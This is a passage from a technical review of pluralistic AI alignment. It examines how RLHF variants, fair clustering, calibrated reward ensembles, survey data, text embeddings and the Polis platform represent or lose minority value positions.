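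The researchers then trained separate language models on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants. Models trained on ratings from liberal, white and female participants improved by 5.0, 4.7 and 3.4 percentage points more, respectively, than those trained on ratings from conservative, Black and male participants, on measures of emotional awareness or toxicity. But agreement about toxicity within each group was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A model for conservatives or for women therefore still averages over large disagreements, and a minority position within either group can disappear.

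Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement before training. Keeping every rating reduced the toxicity of the model's answers about 53% more than replacing each answer's ratings with the majority vote. Some of this difference may come from the amount of data, since each answer had about three ratings on average and a majority vote leaves one. Lower toxicity also doesn't show whether minority views survived. Still, keeping every rating lets a developer look for minorities later, which isn't possible if only majority votes are stored.

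The table sets out how far each experiment tested the protection of small groups.

| Experiment | Smallest group tested | Planted or found | What happens to a group that the method misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues: MaxMin-RLHF | 20% with GPT-2; half when sorting annotators | Planted | Members join the closest reward model, and max-min never checks how they fare |
| Mukherjee and colleagues: SharedRep-RLHF | 1% | Planted, with membership known | Its choices count as those of whichever known group it sits in |
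| Gopinadh and colleagues: PA-RLHF | One third | Planted | Members go to the nearest cluster and share its model |
| Chidambaram and colleagues: EM-DPO | 15% | Planted, using real polls | Members' choices are divided among the other types |
| Chen and colleagues: PAL | The smaller of two groups | Planted | Each member gets the closest available blend |
| *Toward Deployable Pluralistic Alignment in Robotics*: PREC | Varied with the simulated distribution of tastes | Found among simulated users | Members share the policy of the most similar group |
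| Shashidhar and colleagues | One of two clusters among 21 people | Found | Members share a cluster's model |
| Ali and colleagues | Equal-sized demographic samples | Real groups, chosen in advance | It is averaged into its demographic group |

### What max-min gives up

The max-min result does not depend on the size of each group. In the example with secular and religious replies, half the replies end up religious whether the minority is one person in ten or one in a thousand. This is reasonable if the aim is to keep anyone from having a very bad chatbot, but not if a group's influence should be proportional to its size. Max-min also counts a group's preferences whatever they are. One group in Chakraborty and colleagues' test preferred unfriendly answers, and max-min would treat that preference the same way whether the group had two members or thirty. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous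 Preferences* concludes that how to combine groups' rewards is a social and policy question as well as a technical one.

Groups' rewards are also hard to compare because Bradley–Terry predictions depend only on the gaps between scores. Adding 5 to every score from the minority's reward model would leave its predictions unchanged, but max-min would then count the minority as well served and optimize for the majority instead. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this by assuming a restricted form of reward model that puts all groups' rewards on a common scale.

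Chidambaram and colleagues instead use regret, the reward a group would get from its own ideal language model minus the reward it gets from the shared one. Any constant added to a group's scores therefore cancels out. Regret also stops a hard-to-please group from dominating training, since a group that can never score above 1 has no regret once it reaches 1. In the four-country test, training to minimise the largest regret cut it from 3.18 with ordinary DPO to 1.73. Mexico, with 30% of the annotators, had the largest regret in both cases, although Britain was the smallest group. However, the method calculates regret only for the groups that clustering has found, so a group it missed could be doing badly even if every calculated regret were zero.

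A developer can also soften the rule so that the worst-off group doesn't get all the weight. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) keeps a running average of each group's past rewards and gives groups with lower averages more weight in the next round. With the paper's settings, a group averaging 0.7 gets about 2.7 times the weight of one averaging 0.8, but the second still counts. Once all groups' rewards are nearly equal, the method returns to a plain average.

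Srewa and colleagues tested APPA on three small language models, which had to predict how countries or US demographic groups answer survey questions. APPA raised the worst-served group's score by up to 28% compared with plain averaging, and it usually had a higher average score than max-min. But max-min gave the smallest model a higher average score on one of the US tasks, and it gave another model's worst-served group a slightly higher score. Both the rewards and the final scores came from a separate model's predictions of each group's answers, so a group that this model misjudged would be badly served without anyone noticing.

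All these rules depend on where the boundaries between groups fall. In the earlier condolence example, with fifty people at 0, forty at 4 and ten at 8, the two k-means centres are at 0 and 4.8. The message that minimises the distance to the farther centre is at 2.4, which leaves the ten people 5.6 away. With three clusters, the best compromise by the same rule moves to 4. If one more person who wants 10 joined and formed a separate cluster, it would move to 5, farther from ninety of the original hundred people. The calibrated reward ensembles of Halpern and colleagues don't depend on these boundaries, because they never assign anyone to a group.

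## Experiments: methods designed to keep representation proportional

Separate reward models help only the groups that a clustering method finds. Other researchers build proportional representation into the compression, either with fair clustering or by matching the population's split of opinion without putting anyone in a group. Most of their experiments measure average fit. One reports a score for the worst-served group without identifying the group, and none tracks a named minority from the input data to the final output.

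### Fair clustering on ordinary data

Chen and colleagues compared fair clustering with k-means on three public datasets. Iris contains petal measurements for 150 flowers of three species, Diabetes contains medical records for 768 patients, and KDD contains records of network traffic, of which they used 100,000. Any data point could serve as a cluster centre.

Greedy Capture guarantees a factor of 2.41, but it can miss fairer clusterings. It can also neglect a large group. If two distinct groups hold 60% and 40% of the data and k = 2, it may open both centres inside the larger one. The researchers therefore also tested Local Capture, a search procedure that starts with k random centres and a target factor α. It looks for a candidate centre that would bring a full quota of people more than α times closer. If it finds one, it opens that centre and closes the existing centre that serves the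 fewest people. The search ends when no such candidate remains. Since that may never happen, the researchers tried different targets and kept the lowest one at which the search finished quickly.

Closing the least-used centre can remove a small group's only centre. In the four-position population with k = 5, suppose the random start puts three centres at A, one at C and one at D. The 200 people at B can object, so the program opens a centre there. Everyone at A is equally close to all three of A's centres, so each counts as serving at least 700 people. The program therefore closes the centre at D, which serves 40 people, even though two of the three at A are redundant.

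On Iris, k-means and Local Capture both always found clusterings in the exact core, with similar total squared distances. On Diabetes, k-means sometimes missed the exact core, while Local Capture always came within a factor of 1.01 of it. Their total squared distances generally differed by less than a factor of ten. On KDD, k-means was between 1,000 and 10,000 times worse than Local Capture on the fairness factor, and Local Capture was worse than k-means by a similar ratio on total squared distance. Chen and colleagues suspect that outliers caused this conflict between fairness and total squared distance, as in their six-person example.

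A few extra centres removed most of the conflict between fairness and squared distance. The researchers combined the centres from both methods, which gave up to 2k, then deleted as many as they could while keeping the fairness factor within 1.2 times Local Capture's and the total squared distance within 1.5 times that of k-means. For every k up to 10, they needed no more than three extra centres. If preference data behaved like the KDD data, a developer who planned ten reward models could get most of the benefits of both methods with thirteen.

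KDD could also have shown what happens to small groups, because its records are labelled with 23 classes. Three classes make up 98.3% of the data, so the other 20 share roughly 1,700 of the 100,000 records. With ten centres the quota is 10,000 records, so the core guarantees these 20 classes nothing, even combined. K-means may well have kept more of them, since it places centres on outliers. But Chen and colleagues report only distances, so we can't tell which method lost more classes.

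### Drafting principles from public statements

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) uses fair clustering to draft a constitution for training AI. Its method, Grounded Constitutional AI, takes half of the principles from annotators' reasons for preferring one answer to another, and half from the PRISM survey, in which people described in their own words how an AI should behave.

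Annotators' reasons for their choices help because a choice can have several explanations. In one example, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and both candidate replies ask for clarification. The annotator picked the longer reply because the shorter one seemed snarky and dismissive. Someone who saw only the choice might have inferred a taste for detail.

The survey covers topics that rarely come up when people compare answers, often because the model already handles them well. Words related to fairness appear in 11.5% of the PRISM statements but 0.7% of the annotators' reasons. Words related to safety appear in 10.7% of the statements and 2.5% of the reasons.

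The survey statements go through six steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4.1, splits each person's statement into separate principles.
2. The program computes an embedding for each principle.
3. The program applies proportionally fair clustering, with the number of clusters capped so that each one should represent at least three principles.
4. It merges clusters that are nearly identical in the embedding space.
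5. GPT-4.1 writes one summary of the five principles nearest each cluster's average.
6. The program ranks the clusters by how close together their members are, merges any remaining near-duplicates, and keeps the top five.

The cap in step 3 sets a very low quota. With 3,000 principles, the program could form up to 1,000 clusters, so any three similar principles, or 0.1% of the total, would qualify for a nearby centre. However, the quota counts principles rather than people, so one person could fill it by making the same point in three ways.

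Step 6 then removes most of this protection. If there are 1,000 clusters, keeping five discards 99.5% of them, and nothing in the ranking ensures that the five represent the population in proportion. The introduction to *Beyond Preferences* describes the ranking as a measure of centrality in the embedding space, which would directly penalise unusual positions. The procedure in the methods section instead ranks clusters by the mean squared distance within each one, lowest first. Bell and colleagues treat a low distance as a proxy for consensus.

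This score measures how alike the principles are in the embedding space and ignores how many people support them. It also slightly favours small clusters. If two clusters are drawn from equally varied opinions, the expected mean squared distance from the cluster's own average is about a third lower for a cluster of three principles than for one of 300. A tiny group that used almost the same words could therefore win a place over a large group that expressed its view in many ways. Stock phrases about respect or accuracy probably score best.

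A better ranking would have a limited effect because the list is so short. Even if the program had applied fair clustering directly with k = 5, a view behind fewer than a fifth of the principles would have had no guarantee of representation. Bell and colleagues chose ten principles in total to make evaluation easier, and they suggest a much longer list in practice. They also say that developers should treat the result as a draft and ask the people concerned to discuss and ratify it. The ten principles in their draft concern qualities such as accuracy, kindness, impartiality and clear instructions. None concerns a question that divides the population, such as religion.

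The half that comes from annotators' reasons is filtered differently. It uses ordinary hierarchical clustering because the prompts annotators saw may not have touched on their main concerns. Each principle's score is the number of recorded choices it predicts correctly, divided by nine more than the number it applies to. A principle that applies to nine choices and predicts them all correctly scores 9/18, or 0.50, while one that predicts 600 out of 1,000 correctly scores 600/1,009, or 0.59. Principles that rarely apply therefore tend to drop out, as do those that conflict with most annotators' choices.

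The researchers asked 51 people in the United States to compare the draft with a constitution from Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method that uses k-means clustering and infers principles from choices alone.

| Question | Preferred the new constitution | Preferred the earlier method's | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which do you prefer personally? | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Which should govern AI for the US population? | 40 | 10 | 1 |
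| Which has the better moral grounding? | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Which is more coherent? | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| Which could a pluralistic community better accept? | 25 | 10 | 16 |

Fair clustering probably explains little of these large margins. The earlier method's constitution is almost entirely about style, with principles such as using clear paragraphs, while the new one also covers honesty, harm and bias. All 70 written explanations that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new constitution. The new method differs from the old one in more than its clustering, since it also uses different data and makes different use of reasons, and Bell and colleagues didn't test it with k-means in place of fair clustering. A vote among 51 people also can't show whether the list preserved minority positions, since most voters would not hold them.

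When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, the advantage disappeared. The two sets scored about the same on most measures, but the earlier method's principles scored higher on fairness (4.33 out of 5, compared with 4.08). The researchers conclude that people judge a constitution as a whole, so a good list depends partly on how its principles complement each other.

They also trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on each constitution. In response to 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model trained on the new constitution made harmful or violent suggestions 11% of the time, compared with 37% for the other model. The two scored nearly the same on standard tests of knowledge and social bias. These results suggest that the survey principles made the model safer, but the tests don't measure whose values it learned.

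### Matching the split on each comparison

The calibrated rewards of Halpern and colleagues avoid clustering by matching the population's split on each comparison. An ensemble, meaning a weighted set of reward functions, is ε-pairwise calibrated if

average of (ensemble's share for A − population's share for A)² ≤ ε,

where the ensemble's share is the total weight of the reward functions that score response A above its alternative, and the average runs over prompts and pairs of responses that the starting model would produce.

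An ensemble with one accurate reward function per person would have no error but would be far too large. Halpern and colleagues show that a much smaller ensemble can come close to zero error. Suppose a developer picks k people at random and gives each an equally weighted reward function that matches their preferences. If a share p of the population prefers A to B, the expected squared error on that comparison is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some ensemble must do at least as well as the average, so 25 reward functions can achieve a squared error of 0.01.

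The developer can't use the proof to find this ensemble, because nobody observes people's full reward functions. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard even when there is only one prompt and the developer knows the exact split on every pair.

An average error of 0.01 is large enough to hide a minority. If 10% of people disagree with everyone else on every comparison, an ensemble that represents only the majority's view has an error of 0.1², or 0.01. Now suppose 1% of people differ from an otherwise unanimous population on one comparison in ten. Omitting them adds only 0.01² × 0.1, or 0.00001, to the average error. The ensemble would need 25,000 reward functions for the random-sampling argument to guarantee an error that low. A random sample of 25 has about a 78% chance of including nobody from a 1% group.

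Their theorem on removing outliers has the same weakness. Suppose 95% of people hold one view and 5% hold the opposite view on every comparison. The majority's reward function disagrees with a randomly chosen person 5% of the time, and the minority's disagrees 95% of the time, 19 times as often. Under the theorem, a developer who starts with a perfectly calibrated ensemble can delete every reward function that disagrees more than 11 times as often as the best one, with an error of at most 0.01. Here, the deletion removes the minority completely, and the error is only 0.0025.

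The researchers build ensembles by training one reward model at a time. The first learns from the actual split of votes, so a 3–1 vote has a target of 0.75 instead of 1. Each later model trains on the remaining errors, which focuses it on the comparisons that the ensemble gets most wrong. After each addition, the program adjusts all the weights to reduce the total error.

They tested ensembles of up to eight models on four datasets. Their benchmark was the lowest error a single reward model could achieve if it had to side entirely with one response in each pair. For example, that error is 0.25², or 0.0625, on a 75–25 split. On all four datasets, ensembles of two to four models did better than this benchmark on new prompts, and the gains levelled off at around six models.

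The benchmark is easy to beat when people are closely divided. Two equally weighted reward functions with exactly opposite rankings would predict a 50–50 split every time. If p is the majority's share, their squared error minus the benchmark's is

(p − 0.5)² − (1 − p)² = p − 0.75.

This uninformative pair therefore beats the benchmark whenever the average majority share is below 75%. The average was 63% in the MultiPref dataset and 74% in HelpSteer2, so success there is weak evidence that an ensemble has learned real outlooks. The results are more convincing for summaries of Reddit posts, where the average was 84%, and for PersonalLLM, where it was 76%, although the "annotators" in PersonalLLM were ten reward models rather than people.

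The ensembles' members ranked responses differently, especially outside the Reddit data. On the question of whether the Bible is based on facts, the answers that five members ranked highest differed in length and emphasis, and one stressed spiritual guidance more than the others. All five were cautious and fairly neutral. Halpern and colleagues see it as a good sign that the answers stayed within a reasonable range, but someone who wants a plainly religious or plainly sceptical answer would have little to choose from.

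The data also limit how much dissent an ensemble can learn. MultiPref has four annotators per comparison, so a comparison has about a 66% chance of including nobody from a 10% minority. Because the method doesn't use annotators' identities, the experiments couldn't measure how well an ensemble served any particular person or group.

### Matching the share who like a response best

Even a perfectly calibrated ensemble can misstate how many people have a given response as their favourite, since calibration covers only pairs. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, make these favourites the target. They group people by the response they like best and require a language model to produce each response at least roughly in proportion to its group's size. For every response y,

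probability of y ≥ α × share of people whose favourite is y.

Here a higher α is better, unlike in the core, and α = 1 means exact proportionality. There is no quota, so if 1% of people like a response best and α = 0.5, the model must produce it at least 0.5% of the time.

Comparisons don't reveal these shares exactly. Suppose two-thirds of people prefer the first of three replies to each of the others, and two-thirds prefer the second to the third. Each reply could be the favourite of a third of the population, or the first could be the favourite of two-thirds, the third of one-third, and the second of nobody. Both populations would produce the same comparison results.

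But comparisons do put an upper limit on the size of the group whose favourite is y. Everyone in that group prefers y to every other response, so the group can't be larger than y's lowest share in any comparison. Kim and colleagues call this limit u and give each response a probability proportional to it. The table applies their rule to the earlier example of 100 people comparing three replies to a grieving user, where F invokes faith, S is bland and T says that time heals.

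| Reply | Share who like it best | Worst comparison (u) | Output under the proportional rule | Ordinary training, β = 1 | Ordinary training, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 30% | 30% | 23% | 18% | 4% |
| S | 25% | 55% | 42% | 44% | 58% |
| T | 45% | 45% | 35% | 38% | 38% |

The limits add up to 1.30, and α is always at least 1 divided by that sum, or about 0.77 here. F and T each get 77% of their proportional share. The bland reply gets much more than its share because it never loses badly. The rule therefore still favours compromise answers, though less than ordinary training with β = 3 does. The rule also can't distinguish favourites from mistakes, so a reply that nobody wants still gets some probability if annotators pick it by accident in every comparison.

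The guarantee weakens as the number of responses grows. Suppose there are 20 responses and every comparison between two of them splits 50–50. The safest choice is to produce each response 5% of the time. But half the population might like one response best while the other half likes it least. Its proportional share would then be 50%, so it would get only a tenth of that share. Kim and colleagues prove that no method limited to pairwise comparisons can guarantee a larger fraction for every population.

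Their rule also reduces how much a group can gain by lying about its preferences. In one of their examples, a group with 45% of the population can make its favourite the outright winner under standard RLHF by pretending to dislike the favourite's strongest rival. Under the proportional rule, a group with share w can't raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by lying. This limit is loose (55% for a group with 10% of the population), but the measured gains were much smaller.

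The first experiment used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard RLHF recommended films that people preferred to a randomly chosen one 78% of the time (the win rate), but α was zero, so at least one group never got its favourite. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for an output that no alternative can beat on average, had almost the same result. The proportional rule raised α to 0.49 and lowered the win rate to 60%. A developer can choose a balance between these results with a setting that shifts probability towards the responses with the highest u. When this setting was 1, a group that lied about its preferences gained less than 0.1 percentage points on average, compared with 6.1 under RLHF.

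The worst-served film fans therefore got their favourite about half as often as their numbers warranted. This was better than the guarantee, since the 20 values of u averaged 0.189 and summed to about 3.8, which ensures only that α is at least 0.26.

The results were much weaker when the researchers trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B. In one test, the model named a favourite colour from a list of ten, using comparisons from 1,000 simulated people. The other two tests used 52,000 general prompts and two simulated groups, making up 80% and 20% of the population. The groups disagreed about whether answers should suit a schoolchild or a PhD student in one test, and whether they should be friendly or unfriendly in the other. The table compares the proportional rule with DPO, with win rates measured against the original model.

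| Test | Proportional rule: win rate | Proportional rule: α | DPO: win rate | DPO: α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 61.6% | 0.09 | 85.7% | 0.00 |
| Expertise | 76.1% | 0.14 | 77.0% | 0.13 |
| Style | 84.0% | 0.50 | 84.8% | 0.38 |

The proportional rule had the higher α in all three tests, but the values are low. In the colour test, a model that named all ten colours equally often would have an α of at least 0.1, because no group can exceed 100% of the population. The trained model did slightly worse than that. The other two tests had only two types of answer, and in that case the theory guarantees an α of 1, with the types appearing in an 80–20 ratio. Training a language model evidently lost much of this guarantee.

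Part of the shortfall may come from measurement, since GPT-4.1 classified each answer by type. Kim and colleagues say this added noise, and that measuring proportionality in language models is still an open problem.

α comes closer than any other score in these experiments to measuring how a minority fared, but it doesn't show which group was worst served. In the expertise test, that group could have been the 20% minority, with its preferred type making up only about 3% of the answers, or the majority, with its type making up about 11% and the minority getting far more than its share.

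## Survey and embedding data: whether people who share values sit close together

Every clustering guarantee described so far depends on distances. If 200 people share a value position but the measurements place them far apart, no rule based on those distances can give them a centre that is near all of them. Most of the experiments avoided this problem because the researchers created groups whose members wanted the same thing, but real people's choices and written opinions are less consistent.

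### Preferences on two value scales

The largest relevant survey, by Zhang and colleagues, covered 15,000 people in five countries. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and chose among four responses to each. Two responses represented opposite ends of a value scale, one was balanced, and one was the default answer from the language model Llama 3.3. For 70% of the prompts, the scale ran either from traditional to secular or from security to self-expression. Each choice counted as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a person's score was the average of these values.

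In every country, the scores formed a single peak near "balanced", with many people on every side of it. The distributions looked alike across countries, although the same two scales separate countries well in the World Values Survey, which asks about subjects such as God and abortion. Zhang and colleagues suspect that everyday prompts explain the difference.

If scores form a single hump with no gaps, k-means would cut it into slices. If the scores on one scale followed a bell curve and k were 5, the two outermost centres would be about 1.7 standard deviations from the middle, and about 11% of people would be assigned to each. Someone with extreme views would get a centre on their side of the middle, but would share it with many people whose views are milder.

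The scores are also noisy. The main analysis left out default answers, which Americans picked 61% of the time and Indians 35%. If the two scales had equal numbers of prompts, a typical American's score on each scale depends on fewer than three choices. Someone who chose at random three times would score below 0.2 or above 0.8 about 30% of the time. So some of the apparent diversity is due to chance, and the same noise could blur a small, compact group into the hump.

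People with different values can also look alike if the answers they choose between don't reflect those differences. When Zhang and colleagues had language models write four candidate answers independently, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer, and 30% included one that emphasised security. In sets without a traditional answer, traditional and secular annotators would both have to choose by length or tone. Asking one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the figures to 60% and 53%.

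Varying the candidate answers made a large difference in training. The researchers labelled the more traditional answers as preferred and trained a small Llama model on them with DPO. A judge rated the trained model's answers more traditional than the original model's 49% of the time when the candidates were independent and 81% when they were deliberately varied. The researchers then used varied candidates to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the five countries. The median annotator made 67 comparisons.

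### What people ask for in their own words

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries. They asked each to hold six conversations with language models on subjects they chose: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Participants rated up to four replies to their opening message on a sliding scale. The model that US participants liked best, out of 21, had only a 45% chance of coming first when it appeared.

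The researchers also converted the opening messages into embeddings and clustered them with HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN, which found 22 topics and left 30% of the messages as outliers. Of the small neighbourhoods of similar messages, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw would be. One neighbourhood, of people asking whether God exists, contained seven religious and seven non-religious participants. People who asked practically the same question still disagreed about which reply was best, so similar questions are a poor sign of similar values.

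Before the conversations, participants wrote the short statements about AI behaviour that Bell and colleagues later used to draft principles. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) read all 1,500 statements and coded them for about 50 values. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of the statements, and every other value appeared in less than a quarter.

Some features had both supporters and opponents. The last column of the table shows how many centres a developer would need before the opponents met the Hare quota, if they all sat close together.

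| Feature | In favour | Mixed | Against | Centres needed (k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like behaviour | 131 | 22 | 76 | 20 |
| Guardrails on content | 106 | 18 | 38 | 40 |
| Adapting to the user or setting | 183 | 3 | 17 | 89 |
| Seeking a relationship with the user | 43 | 2 | 15 | 100 |

These counts probably understate each position, because people wrote down whatever came to mind first and may have views on subjects they left out. The coding was also subjective, and two human coders agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement).

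The answers suggest two ways in which clustering people by their text could group them wrongly. An embedding might put people together because they use the same word, even if they mean different things by it. By "truth", some participants meant plain facts, some meant hearing all sides, some meant expert consensus, and others meant unpopular claims that they thought political correctness suppressed. One participant dismissed accurate replies about COVID vaccines as propaganda. An embedding might also separate people who want the same thing for different reasons. Among those who rejected human-like AI, some found it creepy, some wanted it to keep its distance, and some feared that it would replace human relationships.

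### Demographic groups and behavioural groups

Demographic traits weakly predict some of these views. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than women to ask for a friendly, supportive AI, but 23% of all participants asked for one, so most women didn't either. People with graduate degrees were about 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness, and people from Germanic Europe were 21 points more likely to ask for careful reasoning. The researchers tested many combinations without prior hypotheses and present these results as leads for later work.

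The strength of the link also depends on the subject. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares five datasets and finds that demographic traits, especially age, predict ratings of toxic comments well but ratings of AI safety poorly. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces another multi-country preference dataset, criticises PRISM for leaning heavily towards Western countries, so PRISM may miss some cultural differences.

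In an earlier project, *Voices in a Crowd*, Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas (2024) looked for minorities in how people answered instead. They used one dataset in which 784 people judged whether news sentences were biased and another in which 398 people gave their views on statements about global warming. They trained a model to predict each person's answer to each sentence without giving it any information about the person, clustered the model's internal representations of those answers, and only then checked who was in each cluster.

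Some clusters matched a minority. In one global-warming cluster, 66% of the labels were Republican, compared with 21% in the whole dataset, and highly educated people were also overrepresented. This group tended to accept technical claims about the climate that others were neutral about, so neither "Republican" nor "educated" alone would have described it. But in the best result on the news data, only 7 of the 19 clusters had a political make-up clearly different from the dataset's, and only 4 had a distinctive level of education. The rest might be value positions that cut across political and educational groups, or might not be meaningful. The method also couldn't separate the 4% of people in the global-warming data whose political affiliation was "other", a category that probably contained several outlooks.

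### What text embeddings measure

Standard embedding models learn from tasks such as search, where two texts count as similar if they cover the same subject. Clustering people by their values requires embeddings that place each person close to the statements they would endorse. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) shows that a standard model can rate opposite opinions as more similar than two statements of the same opinion. In one example, the original text says that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. Changing "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place" reverses the opinion, but the model still gives the two texts a similarity of 0.87. A paraphrase that expresses the original opinion in different words scores only 0.82.

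They explain the error by splitting an embedding into a part that carries a person's stance and a part that carries everything else, such as wording and style. For an original text, a text that agrees with it and a text that disagrees,

similarity to the agreeing text − similarity to the disagreeing text = Δ_S + Δ_T,

where Δ_S is the contribution of stance and Δ_T the contribution of everything else. In the example the total is −0.05. Suppose stance contributes +0.10 and wording −0.15. If a model gave wording a weight of λ, the total would be 0.10 − 0.15λ, and the agreeing text would come out closer whenever λ was below two-thirds. Ordinary similarity sets λ to 1. Blair and colleagues prove that if wording favours the disagreeing text on average, any λ from 0 up to 1 gives a lower expected training loss than λ = 1 itself.

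The problem is hard to see in ordinary discussions because people who agree often use similar words. In eight online consultations where people voted on each other's statements, approval rates were 15 to 20 points higher for the fifth of statements most similar to a participant's own than for the least similar fifth. To separate stance from wording, Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite real opinions in the two ways shown above, which gave 875 hard cases. They then retrained four embedding models on similar rewrites of invented opinions. The table shows how often each model put the statement a person would prefer closer to that person's own text; guessing would score 50%.

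| Embedding model | Real votes: before | Real votes: after | Hard cases: before | Hard cases: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 68.6% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 63.0% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2% | 61.1% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

Kirk and colleagues used the last of these models to sort the PRISM messages by topic. It suits that purpose, but a developer who reused it to find value positions would often group people with opposing values together.

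There is a simpler remedy if participants have voted on a topic. Blair and colleagues left sentence-T5-XL unchanged and used the votes to learn a projection of its embeddings onto 20 dimensions that places people close to the statements they approve of. This scored 77.6% on real votes and 81.1% on the hard cases. It overtook the retrained model with only about 50 labelled comparisons on a topic, but the developer has to learn a separate projection for each topic.

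Better distances did not make the groups much more coherent. Blair and colleagues used data from three consultations on Remesh, a platform where people write comments and vote on each other's. They averaged the embeddings of each person's comments and used k-means to sort people into 3, 5, 8 or 10 groups. They then measured how much more often people approved of comments from their own group than from other groups. The table gives this gap in percentage points, averaged over the four group counts.

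| Topic | Standard embedding | Retrained | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus protests | 8.4 | 10.3 | 10.7 |
| Foreign intervention | 5.6 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Right to assemble | 2.7 | 3.1 | 2.8 |

Random groups gave gaps of no more than half a point, so the clusters contained real information. But camps that approved of all their own comments and none of the others would have a gap of 100. There was little disagreement to find on the right to assemble, since people approved of about 78% of the comments from their own group. Results could also depend heavily on the number of groups, k. On foreign intervention, the projected embedding's gap fell from 11.4 points with five groups to 0.7 with eight. Because the gap is an average, a minority spread thinly over several groups would hardly affect it.

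### Statements that people sorted by hand

Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations*, compared embeddings with human judgement. Experts arranged 20 statements at a time on a flat canvas, placing similar ones close together. Six experts sorted Danish statements about responsible AI and welfare policy, and another six sorted descriptions of how US agencies use AI. The researchers then took three statements at a time and asked which of two was closer to the third.

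The best of 32 embedding models agreed with experts less than the experts agreed with one another. The gap was 27 points on responsible AI, 18 on welfare and 16 on the US data, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. For responsible AI, two experts agreed about 82% of the time, while an expert and the best model agreed about 69%. The model made its clearest errors by following surface vocabulary. It put a complaint about complicated central regulation nearer to a statement about social inequality than to a complaint about slow revision of the Budget Law. Experts put the two complaints near each other because both blame the same institution.

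Models that matched the experts' distances better also produced clusters more like theirs. But the experts' own clusters differed a good deal. In the Danish study, two experts' groupings of the same statements had an adjusted Rand index of only 0.33. The experts within each study also had similar backgrounds, and they judged what the statements meant rather than which ones they would endorse. A developer who corrects an embedding in this way has to decide whose sense of similarity to use, and a minority might sort the statements differently.

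### When a minority is scattered

Suppose 1,000 people write statements about religion in chatbot answers. 750 want secular answers and 250 want religious ones, and both groups are spread evenly over five writing styles. In the embedding, people who share a style but disagree are 1 apart, and people with different styles are at least 10 apart. The developer chooses five centres, so the quota is 200 people, and places one centre at the secular position within each style.

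A quarter of the population, more than the quota, now has no centre that shares its view, but it can't form a blocking coalition. The 750 are already at distance zero, so a coalition would need 200 of the other 250, drawn from at least four of the five ways of writing. No candidate centre is within 1 of people who write in two different ways. The clustering is therefore in the exact core and passes the audit. Lowering the audit's threshold to 50 people would flag the problem, but it would appear as five small groups with separate complaints.

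K-means also misses the five religious subgroups. Giving one of them its own centre would reduce the total squared distance by at most 37.5, but it would force two groups who write differently to share a centre, which would add about 10,000.

An embedding that measured only stance would put all 250 people at one point, and they would be entitled to a centre. But even perfect measurements don't help if the members agree on only one issue. The arithmetic would be the same if the five ways of writing were five outlooks on everything except religion. In a milder example, distance is the share of 11 yes-or-no questions on which two people differ. If members of the minority share an unusual answer to one question and everyone answers the other ten at random, two members differ on 45% of the questions on average, and a member and an outsider differ on 55%. Although the minority is real and stable,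 its members are barely closer to one another than to anyone else.

Pairwise proportionality doesn't have this weakness, because it counts the people who share a preference however far apart they are. With five output rankings, a preference held by 25% of people must appear in at least one, if such an output exists. A developer can also measure distances on one issue at a time, which would group the 250 together. That requires several answers from each person on each issue, and a typical Community Alignment annotator made 67 comparisons, only about seven per issue if there are ten issues. With five reward models for each issue, the developer would also need 50 models. The core needs no list of groups to protect, but this approach needs a list of issues, and a minority united by an issue missing from the list would remain scattered.

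## Deployed systems: opinion groups in Polis and the public constitution exercise

Polis, an online consultation platform, groups people only by their votes on statements and ignores the wording. This avoids a problem with text embeddings, which can place people with opposite values side by side. Participants see short statements one at a time, answer "agree", "disagree" or "pass", and can add their own statements. Governments in Taiwan, Finland and the United Kingdom have used the platform, and Anthropic has used it to draft principles for training a language model. Polis can give a small group a veto over which statements count as common ground, but only if the software identifies it as a group.

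### From votes to opinion groups

The platform's developers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), explain the calculation in *Polis*. The software builds a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, recording agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Most people vote on only some of the statements, and the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. If 90% of voters agreed and 10% disagreed, everyone who never saw the statement gets a vote of +0.8, including people who would have disagreed.

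These averages pull people who cast few votes towards the middle, so the software drops anyone who cast fewer than seven. A consultation about Uber in Taiwan attracted nearly 2,000 people, of whom 1,238 remained after this step and the removal of unsuitable statements. This vote minimum could exclude much of a small group whose members tend to leave early.

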